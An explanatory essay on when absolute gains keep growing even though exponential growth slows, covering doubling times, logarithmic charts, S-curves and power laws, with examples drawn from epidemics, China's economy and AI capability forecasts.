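# Do Absolute Gains Keep Growing When Exponential Growth Slows?

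## What do "doubling time" and "acceleration" mean?

Exponential growth is growth by a fixed percentage in every period. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and so does an epidemic in its first weeks. People usually measure the pace of this growth by its doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but few real quantities grow this way for long. If an economy that used to double in seven years now takes ten, people say that its growth has slowed.

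An economy whose growth slows from ten percent a year to seven may still add more each year than it ever did, because seven percent of a large economy can easily be more than ten percent of a small one. Absolute gains keep growing when exponential growth slows, as long as the doubling time does not lengthen too fast. This matters in the debate over artificial intelligence, where revenue, computing power and measured ability have all climbed steeply. Some people cite the size of the latest gains as a sign that AI is accelerating, while others ask whether the doubling time is getting shorter. These are different tests, because gains can keep growing even when the doubling time is not getting shorter.

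### Level, gain, growth rate and doubling time

The *level* of a quantity is how much of it there is at a given moment. The *absolute gain* is how much the quantity increases in a fixed period, in its own units (dollars, people, hours). The *growth rate* is the gain divided by the level, which CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a unit of an economics textbook, expresses as a percentage. An account that holds $1,000 and earns $50 in a year has grown by 5 percent. At the same rate, it earns $52.50 the next year, so the absolute gain increases even though the growth rate is constant.

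People easily confuse the growth rate with the absolute increase, partly because the word "growth" covers both. Plus Magazine's explainer on epidemics warns that an infection's growth rate is not the rise in cases from one day to the next. That daily rise is proportional to the number of existing cases, so it gets larger every day if the growth rate is constant.

The *doubling time* follows from the growth rate. If a quantity starts at level L and grows continuously at rate g, then after a time t it stands at L × e^(gt). It has doubled once e^(gt) equals 2, and solving for the time gives

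T = ln 2 / g

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The physicist Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, wanted every American to learn a rougher version: divide 70 by the percentage growth per year. At 5 percent a year, a quantity doubles in 14 years.

That shortcut fails at the speeds common in AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete had been doubling about every seven months, which is growth of roughly 230 percent a year. But 70 divided by 230 is 0.3 of a year, or less than four months. The results differ because g in the formula is the rate at a moment, while 230 percent is the growth over a whole year, including growth on earlier gains. For a seven-month doubling, g is about 1.19 per year, and the exact formula gives seven months.

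A doubling time also describes only the current rate, and the rate can change before the doubling is complete. China's output per head grew at an average of 4.52 percent a year between 1960 and 2010. By the rule of 70, output growing at that rate doubles every 15.5 years. CORE Econ points out that the first doubling actually took 22 years and the next about 13.

Here is the simplest case, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year.

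| Year | Level | Gain over the year | Growth over the year | Height on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 cm |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 2 cm |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 3 cm |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 100% | 4 cm |

When a quantity doubles every year, each year's gain equals the level at the start of that year, because doubling adds as much as is already there. Bartlett illustrates this with the old story of a king who must put one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The fourth square gets 8 grains, which is more than the 7 on the first three squares combined.

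In an address of April 1977, which Today in Science History reprints, President Jimmy Carter told Americans that the world had used twice as much oil in the 1950s as in the 1940s, and twice as much again in the 1960s. He added that in each of those two decades people had used more oil than in all earlier history. The second statement nearly repeats the first, though it sounds more alarming. Bartlett derived it from growth of 7 percent a year alone, which doubles consumption every decade.

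Every doubling has this same property, however slow, so the property alone does not make growth "explosive", although *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives it as the reason. Our World in Data (2025) puts the world's population at a quarter of a billion in the early ninth century and half a billion in the middle of the sixteenth. The population grew by as much in those seven centuries as in all the time before them, but nobody would call that growth explosive. One doubling time is enough to tell how fast growth is, but telling whether it is speeding up requires at least two, an earlier and a later one.

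### What a bend in the curve means

On an ordinary chart with one centimetre for each unit, the points in the table stand at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 centimetres. The curve bends upward because each step is taller than the one before. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 8 to 16. The last column of the table gives the heights at one centimetre per doubling, and these points lie on a straight line.

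The slope of that line measures the growth rate. *Exponential growth*, a guide from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), calculates it from early UK Covid-19 data. The running total of cases curved upward on the ordinary chart, while its natural logarithm followed a straight line that rose by 0.251 a day. Dividing ln 2 by 0.251 gives a doubling time of 2.76 days, and a steeper line would have given a shorter doubling time.

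An upward bend on an ordinary scale means that the absolute gains are growing. On a logarithmic scale, an upward bend means that the doubling time is getting shorter, and a downward bend means that it is getting longer. Many real data series bend up on an ordinary scale and down on a logarithmic one.

Readers misread ordinary and logarithmic charts in different ways. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 Lithuanian university students invented Covid-19 curves, half on an ordinary scale and half on a logarithmic one. When asked in which of two one-day intervals Spain's daily cases had risen more, 95 percent of those with the ordinary chart answered correctly, against 42 percent of those with the logarithmic chart. Most of the rest thought the two rises were equal, presumably because they looked equal on the page. But when the students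 had to judge whether the Czech outbreak would follow Spain's large one or Finland's small one, 96 percent of those with the logarithmic chart were right, against 60 percent of those with the ordinary chart. Computer science students did no better at this stage than foreign language students.

The first of these results also holds for real data and a much larger sample. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the running total of American Covid-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020, and asked which of two successive six-day spans had added more deaths. Their regression implies that about 84 percent answered correctly on the ordinary scale and about 41 percent on the logarithmic one. They conjecture that the flattening logarithmic curve gave people the impression of a plateau. On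 the ordinary scale, the curve for the same deaths kept climbing with no sign of improvement.

Romano and colleagues conclude that the media should use ordinary scales by default. That seems right for telling people how many died each week. But it would be bad advice for anyone who wants to know whether an epidemic or a technology is doubling faster than it used to, because an upward curve on an ordinary chart looks much the same whether the doubling time is shortening, constant or slowly lengthening.

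### Two senses of "acceleration"

To accelerate is to go faster, and a growing quantity has two speeds to choose from: units per year, and percent per year.

When Melnik-Leroy and colleagues write that exponential growth "accelerates over time", they mean growth measured in absolute units. A blog post from the AI debate, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, uses the same measure when it takes exponential growth to imply that AI will improve "in absolute terms, faster and faster". Exponential growth does imply this, but many curves that are not exponential also rise faster and faster in absolute terms.

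By "acceleration", economists usually mean a rise in the percentage growth rate. When CORE Econ describes the acceleration of China's growth after the reforms of the late 1970s, it means that the line on the logarithmic chart got steeper. AI forecasters mostly use the word this way too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in several measures, including the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The paper took the logarithm of the time horizon and counted a straight line as a constant rate of progress. By this standard, a horizon that goes from one hour to two to four to eight at regular intervals has not accelerated, although it has been accelerating the whole time in the sense that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues use.

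Forecasters call growth *superexponential* when its doubling time keeps getting shorter. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* asks whether the doubling times of the time horizon will "speed up, slow, or stay the same", and its two forecasters put the chance of superexponential growth at 45 and 40 percent, before counting any help that AI gives to AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the word for a phase in which the growth rate keeps rising. On the path it sketches, AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human researchers, then superexponentially as AI takes over more of the work, and then exponentially again at the speed of machines. In that last phase, the doubling time would be extremely short but constant, so progress could be very fast without accelerating in the forecasters' sense.

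"Acceleration" can mean *growing gains*, where each period adds more than the last, or *shortening doublings*, where each doubling takes less time than the last. Using the more specific term is safer.

Between 1960 and 1995, the doubling time of China's output per head fell from 22 years to 13, and its average yearly gain rose from about $49 to about $144. Over a much longer period, the doubling time of world population fell from nearly seven centuries to the 36 years Bartlett calculated for 1975, and the number of people added each year rose from a few hundred thousand to 76 million.

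Yearly gains can grow without doubling times getting shorter. For example, a quantity equal to the square of the number of years since it began is 100 in year 10 and 400 in year 20. It grows by 21 in the year after year 10 and by 41 in the year after year 20, and its yearly gain never stops growing. Yet it takes about four years to go from 100 to 200, about six to go from 200 to 400, and more than eight to go from 400 to 800. The constant doubling in the table above is another example, since its gains grow while its doubling time stays the same.

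If a person puts $100 a year into a jar, the total doesn't accelerate, because it grows by the same amount each year. Its doubling time also gets longer. Going from $100 to $200 takes one year, from $200 to $400 takes two, and from $400 to $800 takes four.

The remaining combination, shortening doubling times without growing gains, cannot occur. The gain per unit of time is the growth rate multiplied by the level. If doubling times are shortening, the rate is rising, and the level is rising too because the quantity is growing, so their product must rise. Showing that doubling times are shortening therefore also shows that gains are growing, but gains can grow whether doubling times are shortening, constant or lengthening.

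### How the same data can be slowing and accelerating

The absolute gain is the growth rate times the level, so when the rate falls while the level rises, the gain can grow or shrink. If the level rises by a larger factor than the rate falls, the gain grows. One person can then correctly say that growth is slowing, meaning the rate, and another that it is accelerating, meaning the gain.

In *Chinese Premier Li Keqiang’s speech at Davos 2015*, Li (2015) acknowledged that China's growth had moderated, but said that 7 percent growth would now add more than $800 billion a year, more than 10 percent growth had added five years earlier. At those rates, the economy's doubling time had lengthened from about seven years to about ten.

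Li's claim holds even without inflation or a stronger currency, either of which can make an economy look larger when it is measured in dollars at current prices, as Li measured it. For 7 percent growth to add more than 10 percent used to, the economy must have grown by at least 43 percent in between. Five years of growth at 7.4 percent are just enough for that. Li gave 7.4 percent as the rate for 2014, and growth had been higher in the years before.

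China's growth rate fell over five years, and the economy kept growing during that time. A sudden drop in the growth rate, with no time for such growth, reduces the absolute gain. In 1978 Bartlett discussed a report that world population growth had fallen from 1.9 to 1.64 percent a year. With four billion people in the world, the higher rate adds 76 million a year and the lower one about 66 million, so the yearly gain would have shrunk if the drop had come all at once. Bartlett still took little comfort from the report, since at a steady 1.64 percent the next billion people would arrive in 13.6 years instead of 11.7. The yearly gain would also start growing again, and would return to 76 million after about nine years.

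## How much can doublings lengthen before gains stop growing?

Absolute gains keep growing as long as each doubling takes less than twice as long as the one before. This limit separates China's slowdown from the one in Bartlett's example.

Each doubling adds twice as much as the last. The University of Maryland's *Is this growth exponential?* (2007), a teaching page, lists counts of bacteria in a growing culture: 240,000 at 10:10, 480,000 at 10:38 and 960,000 at 11:06. Both doublings took 28 minutes, but the first added 240,000 bacteria and the second 480,000. At the first doubling's average rate, adding 480,000 would have taken 56 minutes, so if the second doubling had taken any less time than that, it would still have added more bacteria per minute than the first.

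The university teaches students that growth is slowing if the doubling time gets longer. That is true of the growth rate, but the gains can still grow. If the second doubling had taken 40 minutes, the culture would still have added 12,000 bacteria a minute, up from about 8,600 during the first doubling.

If one doubling takes q times as long as the last, the average gain per minute is multiplied by 2/q. It rises by 60 percent when q is 1.25, stays the same when q is 2, and falls by half when q is 4.

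### The test for yearly or quarterly figures

Most data are reported yearly or quarterly, and a series may not double even once in the period of interest, so the test has to use growth rates instead. If a quantity grows by 10 percent in a year, from 100 to 110, it gains 10. To gain more than 10 the next year, it must grow by more than 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. In general, if a quantity grows by r in one period, it must grow by more than r/(1 + r) in the next for its absolute gain to increase.

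| Growth in one period | Growth needed in the next for a larger gain |
|---|---|
| 300% | more than 75% |
| 100% | more than 50% |
| 50% | more than 33.3% |
| 10% | more than 9.1% |
| 2% | more than 1.96% |

The faster something grows, the more its growth rate can fall before its absolute gains start to shrink. A company that doubled its sales last year can see its growth rate fall by almost half and still add more sales this year than last. For an economy that grew by 2 percent, the rate can fall by only a fiftieth, which is less than the usual error in the statistics.

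The small declines allowed each year add up, though. Starting from 10 percent, or 1/10, the lowest growth rates that keep the gain from shrinking are 1/11, 1/12, 1/13 and so on, so after ten years the rate can be down to 1/20, or 5 percent. Starting from 100 percent, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A column of growth rates can be tested quickly by dividing 1 by each rate. If the result rises by less than 1 from each period to the next, the gains are growing.

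For example, suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 80, 60, 40 and 25 percent in four successive years. Dividing 1 by each rate gives 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 4. The first two increases between these results are smaller than 1 and the last is 1.5, so the yearly gain should grow twice and then shrink. The actual gains are 80, 108, about 115 and about 101.

### The limit at a single moment

The same condition holds from moment to moment, which is useful for smooth curves. If the level is x and the growth rate is g, the *pace*, meaning the absolute gain per year at a given moment, is g times x.

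Two things change the pace. The level is rising by gx a year, and every extra unit of level adds g to the pace, so the rising level adds g × gx, or g²x, to the pace each year. The growth rate may also be changing. If it changes by g′ a year (a negative number when growth is slowing), this adds g′x. Together,

change in pace per year = (g′ + g²) × x

The level x is positive, so the pace rises exactly when g′ + g² is above zero, which means the growth rate must be falling by less than its own square per year. At 10 percent growth the square is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so at that moment the growth rate must be falling by less than one percentage point a year. Over the whole year the limit is slightly lower, 0.9 of a point as in the table, because the square shrinks as the growth rate falls.

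Absolute gains grow if and only if the doubling time lengthens by less than about 0.69 years (8.3 months) per year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate g. Gains stay constant when g falls at a rate of g² per year. At that rate, 1/g rises by one year per year, so the doubling time rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, years per year.

This condition is easy to meet for fast-growing quantities. If a quantity's doubling time is seven months today, it can lengthen to just over 15 months over the next year without the absolute gain per month ever falling, even though a forecaster would call that a drastic slowdown.

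Economists have studied the same boundary. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) objected that growth theory tends to treat everything short of exponential growth as stagnation. They proposed a family of curves between the two, in which the growth rate falls at a rate equal to a damping coefficient, β, times the square of the growth rate. β is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for a straight line. Between 0 and 1, the gains keep growing even though the growth rate falls towards zero. Above 1, the gains shrink, but the total still grows without limit.

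Groth and colleagues fitted the formula to output per person in several rich countries since 1951, and got values of β from 0.17 for the UK to 1.43 for Germany. On the fitted curves, British output per person takes 32 years to double and then 36 years to double again, while German output takes less than 10 years and then 26. Germany's absolute gains shrink because its second doubling takes more than twice as long as its first. The economists did not insist on their formula, since the same data could come from countries settling into steady exponential growth.

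### Straight-line growth and three ways to measure a doubling

A straight line is the boundary case because its gains neither grow nor shrink. Take again the jar that receives $100 a year. After ten years it holds $1,000, so its growth rate is a tenth per year. After twenty years the rate is a twentieth per year. One divided by the growth rate is the jar's age, which rises by one year per year, and that is exactly the limit.

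How fast the jar's doubling time lengthens depends on how you measure it. At ten years, the jar holds twice what it held five years earlier, so its doubling time measured backward is 5 years. It will take ten more years to double again, to $2,000, so its doubling time measured forward is 10 years. The formula ln 2 / g, which treats the current growth rate g as constant, gives 6.93 years.

| Age of the jar | Backward doubling time | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Forward doubling time |
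|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 6.93 years | 10 years |
| 11 years | 5.5 years | 7.62 years | 11 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 13.86 years | 20 years |

For the same jar, the doubling time lengthens by 0.5, 0.69 or 1 year per year, depending on which of the three measures is used. These figures are the limits for each measure, and using the wrong one can reverse the answer. For example, a backward doubling time that lengthens by 0.6 years per year is below the 0.69 limit but above its own limit of 0.5, so the pace is already lower than it was one doubling ago.

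News reports during the pandemic often used the backward measure. Accemedin's *Growth*, an explainer for doctors, says that if there are 100 cases today and there were 50 three days ago, the doubling time is three days. The forward measure would be better for planning, but nobody can know it until the doubling has happened.

The limit of 0.5 holds for curves of any shape. The backward doubling time is the time since the level was half of today's. If it lengthens by half a day per day, the date of that half level moves forward by only half a day each day. Today's level is always twice the level on that earlier date, so today's gain is twice the gain over that half day, which equals a full day's gain back then. If the doubling time lengthens more slowly, the earlier date moves forward by more than half a day each day, and today's gain is larger than a day's gain was then.

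The same argument gives a limit of one day per day when the doubling time is measured forward from today. If it lengthens at that rate, the date when the level will have doubled moves two days later for each day that passes. The level must rise by twice today's gain over those two days, so the daily gain at that later date is the same as today's.

The usual formula for exponential growth is N = exp(t/τ), where τ is the time in which the quantity grows by a factor of about 2.7. Substituting a steadily lengthening τ into this formula gives the wrong curve. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) replaces τ with 1 + γt, and for any positive γ the resulting curve levels off. With γ equal to 1, it never rises above 2.72 times its starting level. Because the curve is wrong, its levelling off doesn't show that a steadily lengthening doubling time brings growth to a halt.

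But the formula multiplies all the elapsed time by the current growth rate, as if growth had always been that slow, so it loses the growth of the early, faster years. Adding up the growth at each moment, with a rate of 1/(1 + t), gives N = 1 + t, a straight line that never levels off. The growth rate of the ThatsMaths curve is actually 1/(1 + t)², so its doubling time lengthens faster and faster rather than steadily.

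### Doublings that each take 25 percent longer

Suppose that a quantity takes 4 months to double, then 5, then 6.25, with each doubling taking 25 percent longer than the last.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Amount added | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4 months | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 4 | 5 months | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 to 8 | 6.25 months | 4 | 0.64 |
| 8 to 16 | 7.81 months | 8 | 1.02 |
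| 16 to 32 | 9.77 months | 16 | 1.64 |

As long as the pattern continues, the average gain per month grows by a factor of 1.6 with each doubling, because the gain doubles while the time it takes grows by a factor of 1.25. The twenty-first doubling takes 29 years, which is growth of about 2.4 percent a year, but its average monthly gain is about 12,000 times that of the first doubling. A quantity can therefore slow from doubling every four months to growing at the rate of an ordinary economy while its absolute gains keep increasing.

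These numbers follow a power law, meaning that the level is proportional to a fixed power of elapsed time. If we measure time from 16 months before the first doubling begins, the level reaches 1 at month 16, 2 at month 20, 4 at month 25 and 8 at month 31.25. Each time elapsed time grows by a factor of 1.25, the level doubles. The power k therefore satisfies 1.25^k = 2, so k = ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about 3.1.

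If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, and the first takes D, the quantity follows a power law with exponent ln 2 / ln q, where time is measured from D/(q − 1) before the first doubling begins.

| Each doubling takes | Change in average pace per doubling | The level grows as |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as long as the last | × 1.82 | time to the power 7.3 |
| 1.25 times as long | × 1.6 | time to the power 3.1 |
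| 1.41 times as long | × 1.41 | time squared |
| 2 times as long | no change | a straight line |
| 4 times as long | × 0.5 | the square root of time |

The ratio q and the damping coefficient of Groth and colleagues measure the same thing, since q is 2 to the power β.

*Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) describes the early growth of an outbreak with the equation C′ = rCᵖ, where C is the total number of cases so far and C′ is the number of new cases per day. The outbreak is exponential when p is 1 and adds the same number of cases every day when p is 0. For any value in between, the number of new cases per day keeps growing as the total rises.

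The same test applies to the gains of a running total, such as new cases per day. New cases per day increase whenever p is above 0, but they increase by more each day only if p is above 0.5. For that, each doubling of total cases must take less than 1.41 times as long as the last, while less than twice as long is enough for new cases per day to increase at all. Similarly, if each doubling of a company's total sales to date takes 1.6 times as long as the last, its yearly sales grow, but by less each year. People may disagree about whether gains are growing because some mean gains in total sales and others mean gains in yearly sales.

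Chowell and Viboud also show how little the test helps predict where a quantity will end up. They simulated outbreaks with p just below 1, fitted an ordinary exponential curve to the first 15 days, and found that its forecast for the next 15 days soon went badly wrong. With a p of 0.96, each doubling takes only 2.8 percent longer than the last. Yet with one case at the start and their growth parameter of 0.4 a day, their equation gives about 18,000 cases after 30 days, while exponential growth gives about 163,000. The daily number of new cases grows on both curves.

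Some AI forecasts use this ratio directly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an update by the group behind AI 2027, looks at how much AI speeds up AI research once AI does all of that research. In its median case, if only AI's skill in choosing and interpreting experiments improves, each doubling of this speedup takes 20 percent longer than the last, so q is 1.2. Runaway growth requires q below 1, and the forecasters conclude that there is none in this case. But gains keep growing as long as q is below 2. The speedup would grow roughly as time to the power 3.8, so it would still increase by more each month than the month before.

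### Doublings that keep getting shorter

When q is below 1, the gains grow even faster, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population of two that initially grows at 2 percent a year and whose growth rate doubles each time the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.3 and the third 8.7. Each doubling takes half as long as the last and adds twice as much, so the average gain per year is four times as high.

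If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 2. When the first doubling takes 34.65 years, they take 2 × 34.65, or 69.3 years, in total. More generally, if each doubling takes q times as long as the one before and q is below 1, the total time is D/(1 − q), where D is the length of the first doubling.

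One of the AI 2027 forecasts had the same shape. It started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In its superexponential version, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, so the first three took 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months. The blogger titotal calculated in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The first twenty doublings take 39.5 months and multiply the time horizon by about a million, and all the later doublings happen in the remaining 5.5 months.

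That calculation doesn't use the starting level. As titotal points out, the curve would go to infinity on the same date even if the time horizon started at a nanosecond. This is a serious objection to using the curve far ahead, because the curve makes AI's current ability irrelevant to when that happens. The objection is weaker over a few doublings, and the AI 2027 forecasters did switch to a different method once the time horizon crossed a threshold.

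No real quantity becomes infinite, so the ratio must change before the date arrives. ThatsMaths mentions a model by S. von Hoerner in which each doubling of the world's population took half as long as the last, and the population grew beyond all limits by 2025. Sornette and Cauwels consider such a date useful because they think a price on this kind of path has to crash or change course around then or slightly earlier.

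Power laws with q above 1 have the same problem when extended into the past. The quantity that doubled in 4 months and then in 5 would have been zero 16 months before the start, which is just as absurd if the quantity existed long before then. Groth and colleagues did not count this against such a formula, because a pattern of growth may hold for only one period of history. The same reasoning applies to curves that reach infinity, and both kinds are best used only for the years that the data cover and a short time after.

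Forecasts can still depend heavily on q. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that changing this ratio alone in the AI Futures Model could move the date on which AI can do all of a company's coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the ratio's value, and left them out of a simpler model.

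### A one-off slowdown

A doubling time may also lengthen once and then stay constant. According to the web page *linear vs exponential growth*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore pointed out in 1965 that the number of transistors per square inch of a chip had been doubling every year, and he later changed this to every two years.

If the doubling time jumps from T to cT, the pace immediately falls by a factor of c, because the level has not yet changed. The pace then rises with the level and returns to its old value once the level has grown by a factor of c. This takes log₂(c) doublings, each of length cT. If c is 2, it takes one doubling, or 2T. The table below starts with a quantity that doubles every year and switches to doubling every two years at the end of year 4.

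| Year | Level at year end | Gain over the year | Pace at year end, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 11.1, then 5.5 after the switch |
| 5 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 32 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 45.3 | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| 8 | 64 | 18.7 | 22.2 |

The pace halves at the switch and is back at 11.1 two years later. The yearly gains dip less and recover sooner, falling from 8 to 6.6 and reaching a new high the following year, because the figure for year 4 is an average over a year in which the pace was still climbing. The slowdown leaves the quantity at 64 by year 8 instead of 256, but someone who looked only at the yearly gains might take it for a single bad year.

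Absolute gains take much longer to recover from larger slowdowns. If the doubling time becomes 1.5 times as long, gains return to their earlier pace after 0.9 of the old doubling time. If it becomes 4 times as long, recovery takes 8 old doubling times, and if it becomes 10 times as long, recovery takes 33. The same formula gives the nine years in Bartlett's population example, where the doubling time becomes 1.16 times as long and the pace recovers after about a fifth of the new doubling time of 42 years.

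Slowdowns of this kind can also repeat. If the doubling time becomes twice as long after every doubling, the pace of gains halves at the start of each new doubling and climbs back to its old peak by the end. It never exceeds that peak, and the average gain per year is the same in every doubling, as in linear growth. If the doubling time becomes only 1.5 times as long each time, the pace falls by a third at the start of each new doubling and then doubles by the end, so each peak is a third higher than the last.

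## Does a lengthening doubling time mean that gains will soon shrink?

A lengthening doubling time does not by itself mean that gains will soon shrink. On some curves, gains peak soon after the slowdown becomes visible, but on others they keep growing forever even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Early data are rarely enough to tell which kind of curve it is, so a forecaster has to know something about what limits the growth.

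### Curves that slow down from the start

The best-known curve with a limit is the *logistic curve*, an S-curve whose growth rate falls steadily as the level approaches a ceiling. Fernández-Martínez, Fernández-Muñiz and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Mathematical Models of the Short-Term and Long-Term Growth*, used it for the total number of Covid-19 infections. Its growth rate is

g = r × (1 − P/K)

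where P is the level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very beginning, when P is tiny. The pace of gains is g × P. It is close to zero when P is near zero or near K, and it is highest at K/2, where it equals rK/4.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate, compared with the start | Pace, compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
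| 1% | 99% | × 1.01 | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | × 1.11 | 36% |
| 25% | 75% | × 1.33 | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | × 2 | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | × 4 | 75% |

The growth rate falls from the start, but gains keep growing until the level reaches half the ceiling. At that point the growth rate is half its initial value, and the quantity will never double again, because doubling would take it to the ceiling, which it approaches but never reaches.

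Gains peak earlier on the *Gompertz curve*, which Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe death rates and which biologists now use for tumours and growing animals. They peak at 36.8 percent of the ceiling, according to Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*. The growth rate is r × ln(K/P), where r is a constant, K is the ceiling and P is the current size. This rate falls by the same percentage every year, and how far it falls before gains peak depends on where the curve starts. If the curve starts at a thousandth of the ceiling, the doubling time becomes almost seven times as long before gains peak.

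Gains peak at different points on other S-curves. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) covers a wider family of curves, whose gains peak at (s/(1 + s))ˢ of the ceiling, where s is a number that sets the curve's shape. The peak is at 50 percent of the ceiling when s is 1, which gives the logistic curve, and at 79 percent when s is 0.1. For very large values of s, it approaches the Gompertz curve's 37 percent.

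A power law has no ceiling. If its exponent is k, its relative growth rate is k divided by elapsed time, so its doubling time lengthens in proportion to elapsed time. Its absolute gains still keep growing as long as k is above 1.

Suppose a quantity's doubling time is now three times what it was at the start. On a logistic curve, the quantity has reached two thirds of its ceiling and its gains are already shrinking. On the Gompertz curve that started at a thousandth of its ceiling, the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling and its gains are still growing. If the quantity has grown as the square of elapsed time, its gains are three times what they were at the start and will keep growing.

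Growth like this is common in the early stages of epidemics. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, fitted the equation C′ = rCᵖ to 20 outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61, which corresponds to total cases growing roughly as time to the power 2.6. But the fits cover only the first few rounds of infection, and each outbreak had a limited number of people to infect.

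### Why early data cannot locate the peak

The table below shows two logistic curves that start at 1 and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Level with a ceiling of 1,000 | Level with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 |
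| 14 | 943 | 6,210 |

After four years the levels differ by just over 1 percent, which is less than the error in most data. After six years they differ by between 5 and 6 percent. By then the curve with the lower ceiling is less than four years from its peak gains.

Real forecasters face a harder problem because they also don't know the starting level or the initial growth rate. If the curve with the higher ceiling starts 1 percent higher and takes 1.2 percent longer to double, the two curves stay within 2 percent of each other for all six years.

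The date of the peak is less uncertain than its height. Gains peak in about year 10 with the lower ceiling and year 13.3 with the higher one, because each doubling of the ceiling delays the peak by only one initial doubling time. But gains at the peak are about 173 a year with the lower ceiling and 1,733 with the higher one.

All this assumes that the curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slow. Even perfect data from the exponential stretch can't be used to estimate the ceiling. On these curves, gains start to shrink at the moment the doubling time starts to lengthen, so a steady doubling time doesn't guarantee that gains will keep growing.

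They also note that early data can mislead in practice because the first people to adopt a technology are enthusiasts. If everyone else responds to it differently, early sales can't be used to predict when adoption will peak or how widely the technology will spread.

A slowdown can also end without a peak. Growth in Spain's active Covid-19 cases slowed after the country locked down in March 2020. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and confinement to the data up to March 29. They found only a 26 percent chance that the confinement measures would make active cases peak, and a 74 percent chance that the doubling time would lengthen and then settle at a new value. Active cases did peak, around April 18, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on March 30, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong. When they repeated the exercise with error-free artificial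 data, a wide range of outcomes still fitted the data.

### How well forecasters estimate ceilings

When forecasters fit S-curves too early, they tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same mistake, because gains peak at half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating such a ceiling as a minimum, unless there is reason to think growth began to slow early on.

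They cite forecasts of peak oil as an example. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, as did the number of papers predicting an imminent peak. A July 2020 forecast put the eventual number of Covid-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the real number was at least ten times as high.

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they estimated a logistic curve's ceiling from five noisy points before its inflection point, repeating this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are weak evidence that early data can reveal the ceiling, because the researchers had assumed in advance that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and that assumption alone would give an average estimate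 of 1.

Estimates of the ceiling become useful at about the time gains peak. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a rule of thumb based on some 35,000 fits to data simulated from true logistic curves. If the data cover at least half the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. A logistic curve's gains peak at exactly half its range. Forecasts of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreaks in *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* also stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

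### Test scores that end at 100 percent

A forecaster who knows the ceiling in advance can do much better, and many AI benchmarks have a known ceiling of 100 percent. But that ceiling applies only to the test, and any limit on AI ability may be far higher.

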